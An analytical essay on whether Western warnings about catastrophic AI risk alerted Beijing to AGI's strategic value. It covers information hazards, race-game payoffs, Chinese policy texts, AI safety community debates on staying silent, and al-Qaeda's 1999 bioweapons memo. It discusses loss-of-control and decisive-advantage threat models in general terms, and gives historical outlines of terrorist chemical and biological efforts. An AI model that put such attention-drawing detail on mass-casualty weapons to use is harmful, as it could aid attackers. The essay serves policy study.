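# Did warnings about catastrophic AI risk alert China to the strategic value of AGI?

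## The argument and the steps it depends on

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require a system to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require this only for most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, which is further off, is AI far more capable than the best humans in virtually every field. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

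Some people who expect AGI also fear it. In 2023 many leading experts signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Catastrophic-risk advocacy here means any effort, public or private, to persuade people that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a loss of human control. Advocates mostly write for Western readers, but anyone can read their work, including officials in Beijing. Critics, including some AI safety researchers, have raised the alerting argument, which is the worry that such warnings show rival governments how valuable AGI is and so speed up the race they were meant to prevent.

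In its strongest form, the argument starts from the point that showing a machine could end humanity requires showing that it could defeat every army and government that tried to stop it. An official who accepts this, and who trusts his own engineers to keep the machine obedient, has learned of a machine that could decide who rules. A rival may therefore act on the claim about power while discarding the claim about danger. The claim about power is also easier to grasp, because it is obvious why a tireless artificial genius would be useful, while the reasons its makers might lose control of it take some explaining.

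The political prize is called decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are critics of racing to build AGI, reconstruct the argument that AGI could provide such a lead. In their reconstruction, AGI could do most or all labour, and many copies working together could speed up research and economic growth. A country far ahead in wealth and technology could then turn that lead into military superiority.

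They also assign numbers to the incentives, though only the order of the numbers matters. Two states can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), even though both would be better off if both held back. This prisoner's dilemma is roughly how the situation looks to an official who has grasped AGI's power but missed its danger.

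A reader who also takes in the danger may still choose to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect the added risk of catastrophe, but racing still scores higher than holding back, by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back and by 1 to 0 if the rival races. So the alerting argument doesn't assume that the reader misunderstands or disbelieves the warning. He would need some further belief to change his mind. He might doubt that arriving first brings dominance, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go on to lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. Or he might think a catastrophe worse than domination by the rival, a possibility they raise in a footnote and set aside.

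### Why it matters that AGI was never a secret

Warnings could have drawn China's attention to the strategic value of AGI even if the idea was already public. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011), written before the question about China arose, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, where drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk even when the idea is already known. Another is the idea hazard, where a general idea does harm without any details. For example, the thought of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all that a capable physicist needs.

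He reasons that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, most of which lead nowhere. If a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viral attacks, they show its enemies that viruses deserve more effort than explosives or chemicals, even if they reveal no new facts.

China's government had made AI a national priority by 2017, so it did not need a Western essay to discover the field. But facial recognition, factory automation and self-driving cars all competed for the same money, and the worry is that a warning about AGI might persuade officials that general systems are the branch that matters.

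Bostrom's framework also gives a reason not to respond with silence. He noted that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. His framework covers only true information, and he did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are. Whether AGI would bring lasting dominance is far from settled. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it, partly because rivals could steal or copy a leading model. If they are right, a warning that persuaded Beijing otherwise would have spread a false belief, though the resulting race could be just as dangerous.

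### Four steps

A warning could have sped up China's pursuit of AGI only if it reached decision-makers and they believed it. They must then have committed money, chips or talent because of it, and done so earlier or on a larger scale than they would have otherwise.

The easiest step to document is that the warnings reached Chinese readers. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) gathered more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources on four Western essays about advanced AI and estimated that the two most popular essays likely had over a million readers each. There was little official coverage. A state media outlet covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed another. Duff argues that the ideas reach government through academics, journalists and company researchers, who digest foreign debates and pass them on to regulators. This is plausible,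 and he cites research on Chinese AI rules in support, but it doesn't show that any member of the leadership read a summary, let alone one of the essays.

Belief is harder, because an official has to think that AGI is feasible, that it is coming soon enough to plan for, that it would give its owner decisive power, and that his own side could control it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete experience of it. If so, most warnings fail at this step, whoever reads them.

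Chinese leaders who believe AGI is strategically valuable may still not pursue it. They may lack the chips, prefer to spend on hospitals and factories, or see AI as one important technology among many. In April 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk attributed this last view to China's senior policymakers. If leaders do spend on AI, they may do so for other reasons, such as economic growth or independence from American suppliers.

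The argument also depends on what would have happened without the warning. Several Chinese companies were pursuing AGI independently, and the head of the AI company DeepSeek has called it his firm's destination. An official who first heard of AGI from a Western open letter might otherwise have heard of it from a Chinese entrepreneur half a year later. In that case, the letter only made the official aware of AGI six months sooner.

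Any acceleration that remains after these four steps has to be weighed against an opposite effect, because the same message may also spread caution. Duff thinks Chinese coverage of Western essays makes Chinese developers less likely to build advanced systems without understanding the risk of losing control of them, and gives diplomats from both countries a shared vocabulary.

### A worked example

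The numbers here are purely illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that a warning reached Chinese decision-makers, a 0.3 chance that they believed it if it did, and a 0.5 chance that they acted on it if they believed it. Suppose too that acting on it brought China's effort forward by six months compared with what would have happened anyway. The expected acceleration is

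0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 6 months = 0.81 months,

or about three and a half weeks. The average hides a lopsided bet. The chance that the message got all the way through is 0.135, so on these figures there is a roughly one-in-seven chance of a six-month speed-up and a six-in-seven chance of none.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, raising any one of them by 10 per cent raises the result by 10 per cent, but some can rise further than others.

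| Input | In the example | Changed to | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 months |
| Believed | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.70 months |
| Acted on | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.62 months |
| Speed-up over the counterfactual | 6 months | 12 months | 1.62 months |

Of the three probabilities, belief affects the estimate most. Proving that every member of the leadership had read the warnings would add less than three days to the estimate, while proving that they were convinced would more than triple it. A Chinese translation of a Western essay is therefore weak evidence of harm, since it shows at most that officials could have read it. The speed-up has no upper limit, but it is zero if Beijing would have made the same commitment in the same month anyway. In that case the total is also zero, however firmly officials believed what they read.

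Any caution the same warning prompted counts in its favor. If it had a one-in-ten chance of persuading China to delay a dangerous step by nine months, the expected delay would be 0.9 months, and the warning would have done slightly more good than harm. But caution rarely takes the form of a delay measured in months. It might mean safety research, stricter testing or a willingness to negotiate, and converting those into delay is guesswork.

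Ambition to build AGI and caution about it both depend on believing that it would be powerful. ChinaTalk staged its 2025 assessment as a debate, in which one of the two voices observed that a person who doubts that AI will be transformative has no reason to fear extinction from it either. A higher estimate of officials' belief in AGI's power therefore implies that warnings have a larger effect, but leaves open whether they encourage ambition or caution. That depends on whether officials who accept that AGI would be powerful also accept that they themselves might lose control of it.

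### Three messages that travel together

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from treating at least three kinds of Western message about powerful AI as one. Catastrophic-risk advocacy is the warning that AGI is dangerous to everyone, including whoever builds it. Race advocacy is the call for one's own country to build AGI before its rivals do. In 2024, for instance, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. A capability demonstration is a public event or product that shows what AI can already do, such as the victories of the Go-playing program AlphaGo or the release of ChatGPT.

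Warnings, race advocacy and demonstrations would each affect a rival differently. A warning conveys an opinion about what the technology might become. Race advocacy signals intentions, and a government may respond to it without believing claims about superintelligence, simply because the other side seems to be arming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races changes its opponent's perceived incentives and may bring about the race it feared. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if the American race narrative takes hold. People sometimes cite this claim about race advocacy as if it were about warnings. Demonstrations provide evidence of feasibility. Bostrom remarked that merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. Demonstrations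 can also convince a sceptical official at the belief step, where an essay would not.

Warnings about AGI, American talk of winning and forecasts of its arrival often appear together. All four essays in Duff's study predict superintelligence within a few years and treat competition between the United States and China as a central theme. In one of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of AGI is a reason for America to build up a lead, so that it can slow down for safety later. A Chinese reader alarmed by that essay could be reacting to the danger, to the American ambition or to the forecast. The few cases in which one message arrived without the others deserve more weight. But Beijing could have ignored the warnings and still reacted to ChatGPT or to American talk of winning, so evidence of its response to one does not establish its response to the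 others.

### How Beijing signals policy

Outsiders have to judge most of this from published texts, some of which carry much more weight than others. *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) quotes Alice Miller, a specialist in Chinese politics, as saying that the authority of an official comment depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy.

The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, is at the top. The state news agency Xinhua publishes short summaries of its meetings, called readouts. Some cover regular business, including a quarterly review of the economy. Others follow study sessions, which according to ChinaTalk are regular two-hour meetings on a topic that Xi Jinping, the party's General Secretary, considers a priority. An expert usually lectures, and Xi's closing remarks set the party's position. *At the 20th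 Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), translates the readout of the April 2025 session, the first on AI since 2018. Because readouts are brief and formulaic, a new phrase in one is significant, but a missing phrase is weaker evidence. CSET's Helen Toner noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session that the readout did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. The readout shows what the leaders chose to publicise, and perhaps what they cared about, but they surely discussed more than Xinhua printed.

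Formal plans come from slightly lower-ranking issuers but bind the bureaucracy more tightly. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues some of them, such as the 2017 plan for AI, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The five-year plans are the broadest. The newsletter AI Safety in China, in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counts them among the country's most authoritative documents because they shape budgets and officials' incentives for years. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society cautions in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the latest plan that five-year plans now offer high-level guidance more than planning in the old sense. The premier's annual Government Work Report sets priorities for a single year. Ministries and provinces also issue their own documents, which have less authority but often show where the money goes.

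Party media have their own ranking. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes *People's Daily* as the party's official mouthpiece, and an editorial there speaks for the Central Committee. *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal of theory, prints leaders' speeches and explains doctrine at length. Articles under pen names that stand for an institution rank a step lower. "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of China", appears to belong to the international desk of *People's Daily*. *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* traces the writing teams behind such articles to the split between China and the Soviet Union in the 1960s. A signed article by a professor or a retired minister ranks lower still, even in *People's Daily*. It shows what the editors were willing to print, but the views are the author's own. Commercial technology outlets and social media accounts rank lowest and are evidence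 only of what circulates.

This ranking needs some care because, as 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* points out, Miller and her colleague Michael Swaine developed it for statements about relations with the United States, not for domestic policy. The principle still applies well enough there. Lower-ranking texts can also clarify higher-ranking ones, since party newspapers often explain a terse line from the Politburo in the following weeks.

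### One Chinese term, two meanings

That habit matters a great deal for the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), literally "general artificial intelligence". It can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a system such as a chatbot that handles many tasks rather than one. When the Politburo used the phrase in April 2023, the South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated it simply as "AGI". ChinaTalk's sceptical voice points to a *People's Daily* article from a couple of months later, which cited the Politburo meeting and explained the difference between specialised and general-purpose AI. The article discussed versatility and did not mention machines that outthink people.

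William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET reject this distinction. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they told Mercy Kuo that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but worried that people would misconstrue the abbreviation "GAI". Hannas and Chang have studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and find the two terms interchangeable, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is good evidence of what people who write about AI professionally mean by the term, but weaker evidence of what a committee of politicians meant when it took up the phrase a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The politicians may have meant "things like ChatGPT". Readers have to judge the meaning from the context of each document, and a translator who writes "AGI"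 has already made that judgement for them.

Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, reads the 2017 plan as the start of a steady pursuit of AGI, at first implicit and later explicit. Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, finds that the 2017 plan and its successors rarely mention general systems, and dates the shift to April 2023. If Johnson is right, Beijing was interested in AGI years before ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, so the warnings did less to cause that interest. On Heide's reading, the interest is recent and began around the time that both ChatGPT and the warnings appeared. If the Politburo meant only general-purpose AI, its words in 2023 are not evidence that any of its members believed in AGI.

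## How AI safety researchers weighed silence against warning governments

Nearly ten years before the Politburo first mentioned general AI, some of the people most worried about AGI were debating whether to tell governments about it. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing future suffering, raised the question in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He thought there was a decent chance that governments would build AGI first, perhaps by seizing a private project. He feared that hostility between them would make them careless, and he considered a race between the United States and China a reasonable possibility. When he described this to a friend, the friend said it might be better not to spread the idea, because governments that took an AI arms race seriously might start racing sooner, which would leave less time to work out how to make AGI safe.

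This is nearly the present form of the alerting argument, although the friend meant governments in general, not just China's. Tomasik asked for people's views in two private conversations before he posted *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, and he asked his readers the same question in the essay itself. One commenter there asked whether he had really just published an idea while unsure whether anyone should publish it. Another replied that a forum post was hardly a campaign aimed at government circles.

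Tomasik's gut feeling was that talking was not too risky. He thought films had already made super-powerful AI familiar to everyone, so the basic idea was hard to contain. Officials could not design inspections or restrictions for a technology that nobody had described to them. If they started thinking about it decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate before they lost much ground, whereas if they started late they might panic and build up their own defences. He also thought a concrete account of an arms race would win more people over to international cooperation than a general appeal to harmony. He had never heard anyone else criticise risk analysts for talking too much about military races, though he admitted that analysts who thought such talk dangerous would keep quiet.

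The reason about films was always weak, because a minister does not learn from a film that serious engineers expect AGI within his career, and Bostrom's attention hazard works through that kind of signal. The reason about time made sense in 2013, when Tomasik could say that most AI research happened in public and that a country lost little by waiting. It weakens as AGI gets closer, since a government that first takes the idea seriously three years before AGI arrives has little time to negotiate and a lot to lose by holding back. The reason about inspections has not weakened.

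The essay also contains weak evidence for the friend's side, from a single conversation described in a footnote. Tomasik quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had talked with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point about the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design ever more capable successors. The consensus there was that the American government would not try to prevent AI more capable than humans, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first, and a Chinese system would be far more dangerous to the United States than an American one. Chalmers had no interest in promoting a race, and his listeners thought their government would go ahead even though they had heard about the danger as well as the power.

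Another LessWrong commenter wrote, "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power," and did not know whether a warning would make a disaster more or less likely. Someone else hoped governments would not notice AGI until it was too late for them to build it, and thought people should encourage this if it seemed to be happening. Tomasik replied that he was not sure he wanted that, because a race between two governments might at least end in a treaty, while a scramble among many private developers would be much harder to stop. If he was right, alerting governments could do good even if it made them more ambitious.

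### From whether to speak to how to speak

Soon after the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the question harder to contain by presenting the case for decisive strategic advantage to a much wider audience. In a chapter that Tomasik later summarised, Bostrom argued that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik answered that they would not share what they learned about making it more powerful either, so the effect on safety was unclear. The book also discussed how states might behave, and Rendall and colleagues draw on it to describe how a state might go to war to stop a rival on the verge of a decisive lead.

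China had already announced its AI ambitions by the time two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, took up the subject, so silence was no longer much of an option. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They argued that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. They also asked how researchers should respond, and explored other ways to describe the rush towards powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at a leading conference on AI and ethics.

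Tomasik's friend feared that governments would learn how powerful AGI could be, while Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that governments would come to see its development as a contest. Someone who accepts Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument can keep warning about catastrophe as long as they do not present AGI as a prize. This is hard to do, because a machine that could defeat every army sounds like a prize however carefully one describes it.

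### After ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed some people's minds about staying silent. One contributor to a forum for effective altruists, a movement that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, had until then been "slightly against talking to governments about AGI", worried that officials would invest in the technology and speed up its development. Once ChatGPT had set off a race anyway, talking to governments seemed to the contributor to be one of the best remaining ways to avert a catastrophe.

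The contributor admired a letter in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, who had called for a worldwide shutdown of the largest AI training runs. The contributor thought that no government would agree to this at once, but that a frightening incident might change opinion in Washington and Beijing very quickly, so officials should prepare to act within weeks instead of years. That meant getting to know their foreign counterparts, drafting treaties in advance and getting used to the idea of military action against a rogue data centre. The contributor also wanted to ensure that nobody used the risk of extinction as a cover for gaining an advantage over another country, or was suspected of doing so.

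In the worked example's terms, ChatGPT had reduced the speed-up that a warning could cause, because governments would now become interested with or without one. This is persuasive for interest in AI generally but less so for interest in AGI, since a minister can be impressed by a chatbot without imagining that its successors could decide who rules. A warning would still tell such an official something new, so the old worry about shortening timelines still applies, though less strongly. The first person to reply to the post raised a version of it, arguing that restraints on well-intentioned developers would only give bad ones an advantage.

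In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a May 2025 talk to AI researchers and policy people, former Pentagon official Mark Beall recalled that many people, including some in the room, had until recently believed that engaging Washington on AGI was dangerous and "called it an info hazard" (Beall 2025). He thought this silence had left many people in Washington unaware that AGI could arrive soon, or inclined to discount the possibility, with perhaps only three years left to prepare.

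Beall's account is good evidence that the view was common enough to need an answer in front of that audience, but weaker evidence that silence caused officials' ignorance. He supported that claim only with his own impression. Officials had other sources, including Bostrom's book and the 2023 extinction statement, and some of those he found unprepared may have heard the warning and taken it for science fiction.

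His speech also shows what a government might do if it believed a warning. Beall wanted tighter export controls, a faster missile defence programme, rapid adoption of AI by the military and a country that would "not just defend but dominate". He also wanted much more money for research on keeping AI under control, and a "grand bargain" with China, because in his view neither side could win a race to AGI. A Chinese reader of the speech would have seen all of these proposals. People who had kept quiet for fear of an arms race could find that fear confirmed in the export controls and military measures, while people who favoured speaking out could point to the research funding and the proposed bargain.

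### The accusation from within

Six months before Beall's speech, some people in the same community had reached nearly the opposite verdict. When a commission that advises Congress proposed its Manhattan Project-style AGI programme in November 2024, a user called Larks posted the news on the effective altruists' forum under the title *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Larks, 2024). In the replies, a commenter called sapphire wrote of having cried all day and added, "And we contributed to this." Sapphire thought the movement had been careless and self-aggrandising.

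Much of the argument was about Aschenbrenner, whose June 2024 essays urged America to stay ahead. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Aschenbrenner owed a good part of his ideas and influence to the AI safety community and would probably not have written the essays without it. Another participant, akash, asked whether the community had made him write the chapter about beating China, and said the community's consensus seemed to be against starting a great-power war.

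One commenter bluntly said that the AI safety movement had always tried to convince people that superintelligent AGI was imminent and immensely powerful, so it should not be shocked that some people ignored the danger and responded by trying to build it first. Another replied by asking whether he was supposed to lie. He wrote that AGI probably was powerful and that everyone would notice as it arrived. He added that a substantial part of the movement had kept quiet about AI's power and urged others to do the same, which he thought was a mistake.

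That reply fits Beall's recollection that others talked too little, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the movement simply talked too much. Some people could have said too much while others said too little. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the signatories of public letters argued in public, while others declined to brief officials. This may have been a poor combination, because anyone who looked, including people in Beijing, could find the case for AGI's power, while the people best able to explain the danger to governments in person held back.

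Karthik Tadepalli also pointed out in the thread that many AI policy people supported American controls on chip exports to China. He called such controls a declaration of hostility and argued that nobody who wanted to prevent an arms race could pick a worse policy. Habryka would not go so far, but he too thought the work on export controls had been bad and likely to worsen the race. If they were right, the movement's lobbying gave Beijing a reason to compete even if no one there read the warnings, because officials could see the effects in the price and supply of chips.

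Habryka had made the other charge earlier, when he explained the closure of the Lightcone offices, a workspace for AI safety researchers. He believed that the community's ideas had played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the community had probably brought powerful AI closer as a result. He called this a feeling, and companies with no interest in safety might have built similar systems a little later. But if he was right, the warnings may have affected China most by helping to create the companies whose products, rather than the warnings themselves, then convinced people, including officials in Beijing, of AI's strategic value.

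### Who makes the charge about China

Few national-security or policy writers have publicly claimed, under their own names, that warnings about catastrophic risk alerted China to AGI. The claim comes mainly from people in or near the AI safety movement, who often write under usernames and usually mean governments in general or the American government. There may be a selection effect, like the one Tomasik noticed, because people who believe that talking about AGI is dangerous have a reason not to publish articles about it.

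The nearest thing to a prominent statement that warnings could alert rival states was Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It complained that the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine "fuels competition between nations" that want to benefit from it and control it, but the passage named no country and gave no example. The editorial also argued that doomsday talk served technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price and Connelly (2023), a philosopher and a historian, replied in *Nature and the Machines*, disputing the demand to set existential risk aside in favour of present harms, which was the larger quarrel at the time.

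Other critics who mention China tend to blame something other than warnings about risk. In 2024 Grace Werner wrote in Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that rhetoric and lobbying meant to galvanise Western efforts created "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". Her example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on what China would do if it took the lead, which is race advocacy. In *Winning Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that an American dash to AGI would set other countries racing because they would then know it was possible. A 2026 essay, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, argued that the hostility towards China in an essay on AI risks by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made an arms race more likely. Its author did not object to Amodei's description of the dangers and came to share his worries about them.

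In a 2026 chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a rival account of where the race talk came from, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and his co-authors have since traced the story to technology companies, and one of them describes their findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The story's sources include an essay against AI safety regulation by the investor Marc Andreessen, who thought the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. Andreessen did not want to spread the safety movement's warnings, so at least some of the race talk would have reached Beijing without the movement.

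### What silence could have achieved

Silence keeps an idea secret only while nearly everyone who holds it stays quiet. Tomasik referred to the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each act alone and the least cautious of them decides the outcome. As an illustration, if a hundred people could credibly brief an official about AGI, and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that all of them would stay quiet for a year is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. Over two years it is under 2 per cent. With only ten such people, the chance for one year is about 82 per cent. A pact of silence might have been realistic for a small circle in the early 2000s, but it was not once Bostrom had a bestseller and company chiefs were giving interviews about superintelligence.

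A few people warning about AI attract less attention than many, so restraint could have delayed official interest even if it could not prevent it. A year's delay is useful if researchers spend it making AI safer, and this seems the best argument for those who kept quiet before 2022. But it also complicates the case for silence, because a delay is much less useful if nobody prepares during it, and some of that preparation has to happen inside governments.

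Silence would also rule out agreements on catastrophic AI risk. Tomasik suggested that, if talk of AI arms races proved too dangerous, people could promote international cooperation on other grounds without revealing their concern about AI. That might improve relations between Washington and Beijing, but negotiators cannot agree to limit training runs or count chips to prevent a danger they don't know about.

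The value of an agreement between the two governments depends on their incentives to race or hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous. They reason that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival, a race would raise the risks of great-power war, losing control of the technology and undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same.

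The version of the earlier race game that allows for catastrophe can be changed slightly so that the dangers of racing reduce the lone racer's payoff to 2. Holding back then becomes the best response to a rival that holds back (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), while racing remains the best response to a rival that races (1 rather than 0). Each government's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do, and a shared understanding of the danger can change that expectation, while silence cannot.

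This answers the alerting argument better than it may seem to, because part of it works even on an official who believes only in AGI's power. If a lead in AGI would let one state dominate the others, they have a reason to attack before it gets there, and the leader has a reason to worry about an attack even if it isn't worried about losing control of AGI. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, though they think one might risk it if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. The threat to liberal democracy is unlikely to trouble the Chinese Communist Party.

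Even officials who accept the whole warning may not put survival first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare a future race with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid lagging behind a rival. The consensus at West Point was an early, milder version of this attitude.

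Trust would also be hard to create through warnings alone. In a comment on Tomasik's post, James Miller quoted a scenario from his book *Singularity Rising* in which an American president calls the Chinese premier and urges him to slow down China's AI programme before it destroys everyone. The premier denies having a programme, and the president supposes the premier suspects him of lying to gain time for the American programme. The president then admits to his generals that he would have been willing to lie.

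## Two weapons precedents: al-Qaeda's memo and Flyorov's letter

The people who debated whether to stay silent were mostly guessing how a rival would react to a warning. Two older cases involving weapons of mass destruction offer some evidence. In 1999 a leader of al-Qaeda wrote that his enemies' fears had drawn the group's attention to germ and chemical weapons. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and concluded that the West was working on a bomb.

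### Zawahiri's memo

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent an electronic message to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, about a book on biological and chemical weapons he had mostly read. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He thought them as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against, and suggested hiring a specialist as the fastest and cheapest way to start. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message at length in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

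The memo comes from a computer that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled. He needed to replace a smashed laptop and paid $1,100 for two machines, which the seller said came from Atef's office (ArtsJournal, 2004). *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001) described hundreds of files on the desktop machine, dating from early 1997 to the autumn of 2001. A US intelligence official told reporters that al-Qaeda had apparently used it (Taipei Times, 2002). The author's identity is slightly less certain. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* called the memo "apparently written by" Zawahiri. But searchers near Kandahar separately found letters to him from a microbiologist about obtaining anthrax, so it is hard to doubt that he ran such a programme.

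Zawahiri's account of the cause needs more caution. He was writing privately to a colleague, so he had no reason to mislead outsiders. But he was also trying to win support for a project, and complaining that the enemy had noticed these weapons first was a good way to do it. He didn't say whose warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan, but the broadcast came seventeen months before the memo. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons who drew the link to Cohen, believes that officials and journalists who exaggerated the threat probably stimulated al-Qaeda's interest, as the title of his *The Self-Fulfilling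 Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009) suggests. George Tenet, who headed the CIA at the time, instead traced that interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, which was a demonstration of such weapons rather than a warning about them.

American warnings did not give al-Qaeda the idea of mass-casualty weapons. *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (Wesley 2005) recounts that the group was trying to buy uranium in Sudan by late 1993 or early 1994, and that Atef, who received the memo, was already in charge of acquiring such weapons. Al-Qaeda seems to have concentrated on a nuclear deterrent until 1999, although swindlers apparently sold it worthless material more than once. Wesley thinks frustration with the nuclear effort may explain the turn to biology. On this reading, the warnings pointed a group that already wanted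 mass-casualty weapons towards biological ones, which it had neglected. This is a clear example of Bostrom's attention hazard, and Zawahiri's own words are better evidence for it than anything available on AI.

### What al-Qaeda did next

The group moved quickly but spent little. According to the Long War Journal (2005) chronology, al-Qaeda's ruling council approved the project on 7 May 1999, code-named it "al-Zabadi" (curdled milk or yogurt), and gave it $2,000 to $4,000 to start. The council put the chemist Abu Khabab in charge, and later that month he and Zawahiri discussed making a nerve agent from insecticide, with an additive to help it through the skin. Within months Zawahiri thought the work had wasted effort and money. By comparison, an al-Qaeda member had arranged a price of $1.5 million for the uranium in Sudan, at least 375 times the project's starting budget.

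Zawahiri then followed his own advice and looked for specialists. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, travelled in Europe and visited a high-security laboratory, but he reported in his letters that he could not get a dangerous strain of anthrax or vaccines to protect the staff, and he complained about money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. Sufaat worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American invasion in October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it.

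Accounts differ on how close they came. Harmouch (2025) writes in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. The WMD Commission, appointed by the US president, found in its 2005 *Case Study* of Afghanistan that the biological programme was further along than American analysts had believed before the war. It cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an unnamed agent, probably anthrax, but questioned their reliability, and it confirmed that the group had no large-scale biological capability. Hambali, the Indonesian militant who had introduced Sufaat to Zawahiri, told interrogators that Sufaat never got a strain that causes disease. On balance, the evidence suggests that al-Qaeda had trained people, some equipment and a serious intention, but no weapon.

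Al-Qaeda had wrongly believed that these weapons were easy to make. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, but the only anthrax it could get was a harmless vaccine strain, and its nerve gas killed 13 people in a crowded subway. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), finds that terrorists' unconventional weapons stayed crude for the next quarter century. He fears that AI and synthetic biology may now remove the barriers. If they do, the warning that misled Zawahiri in 1999 would become accurate and more dangerous to repeat.

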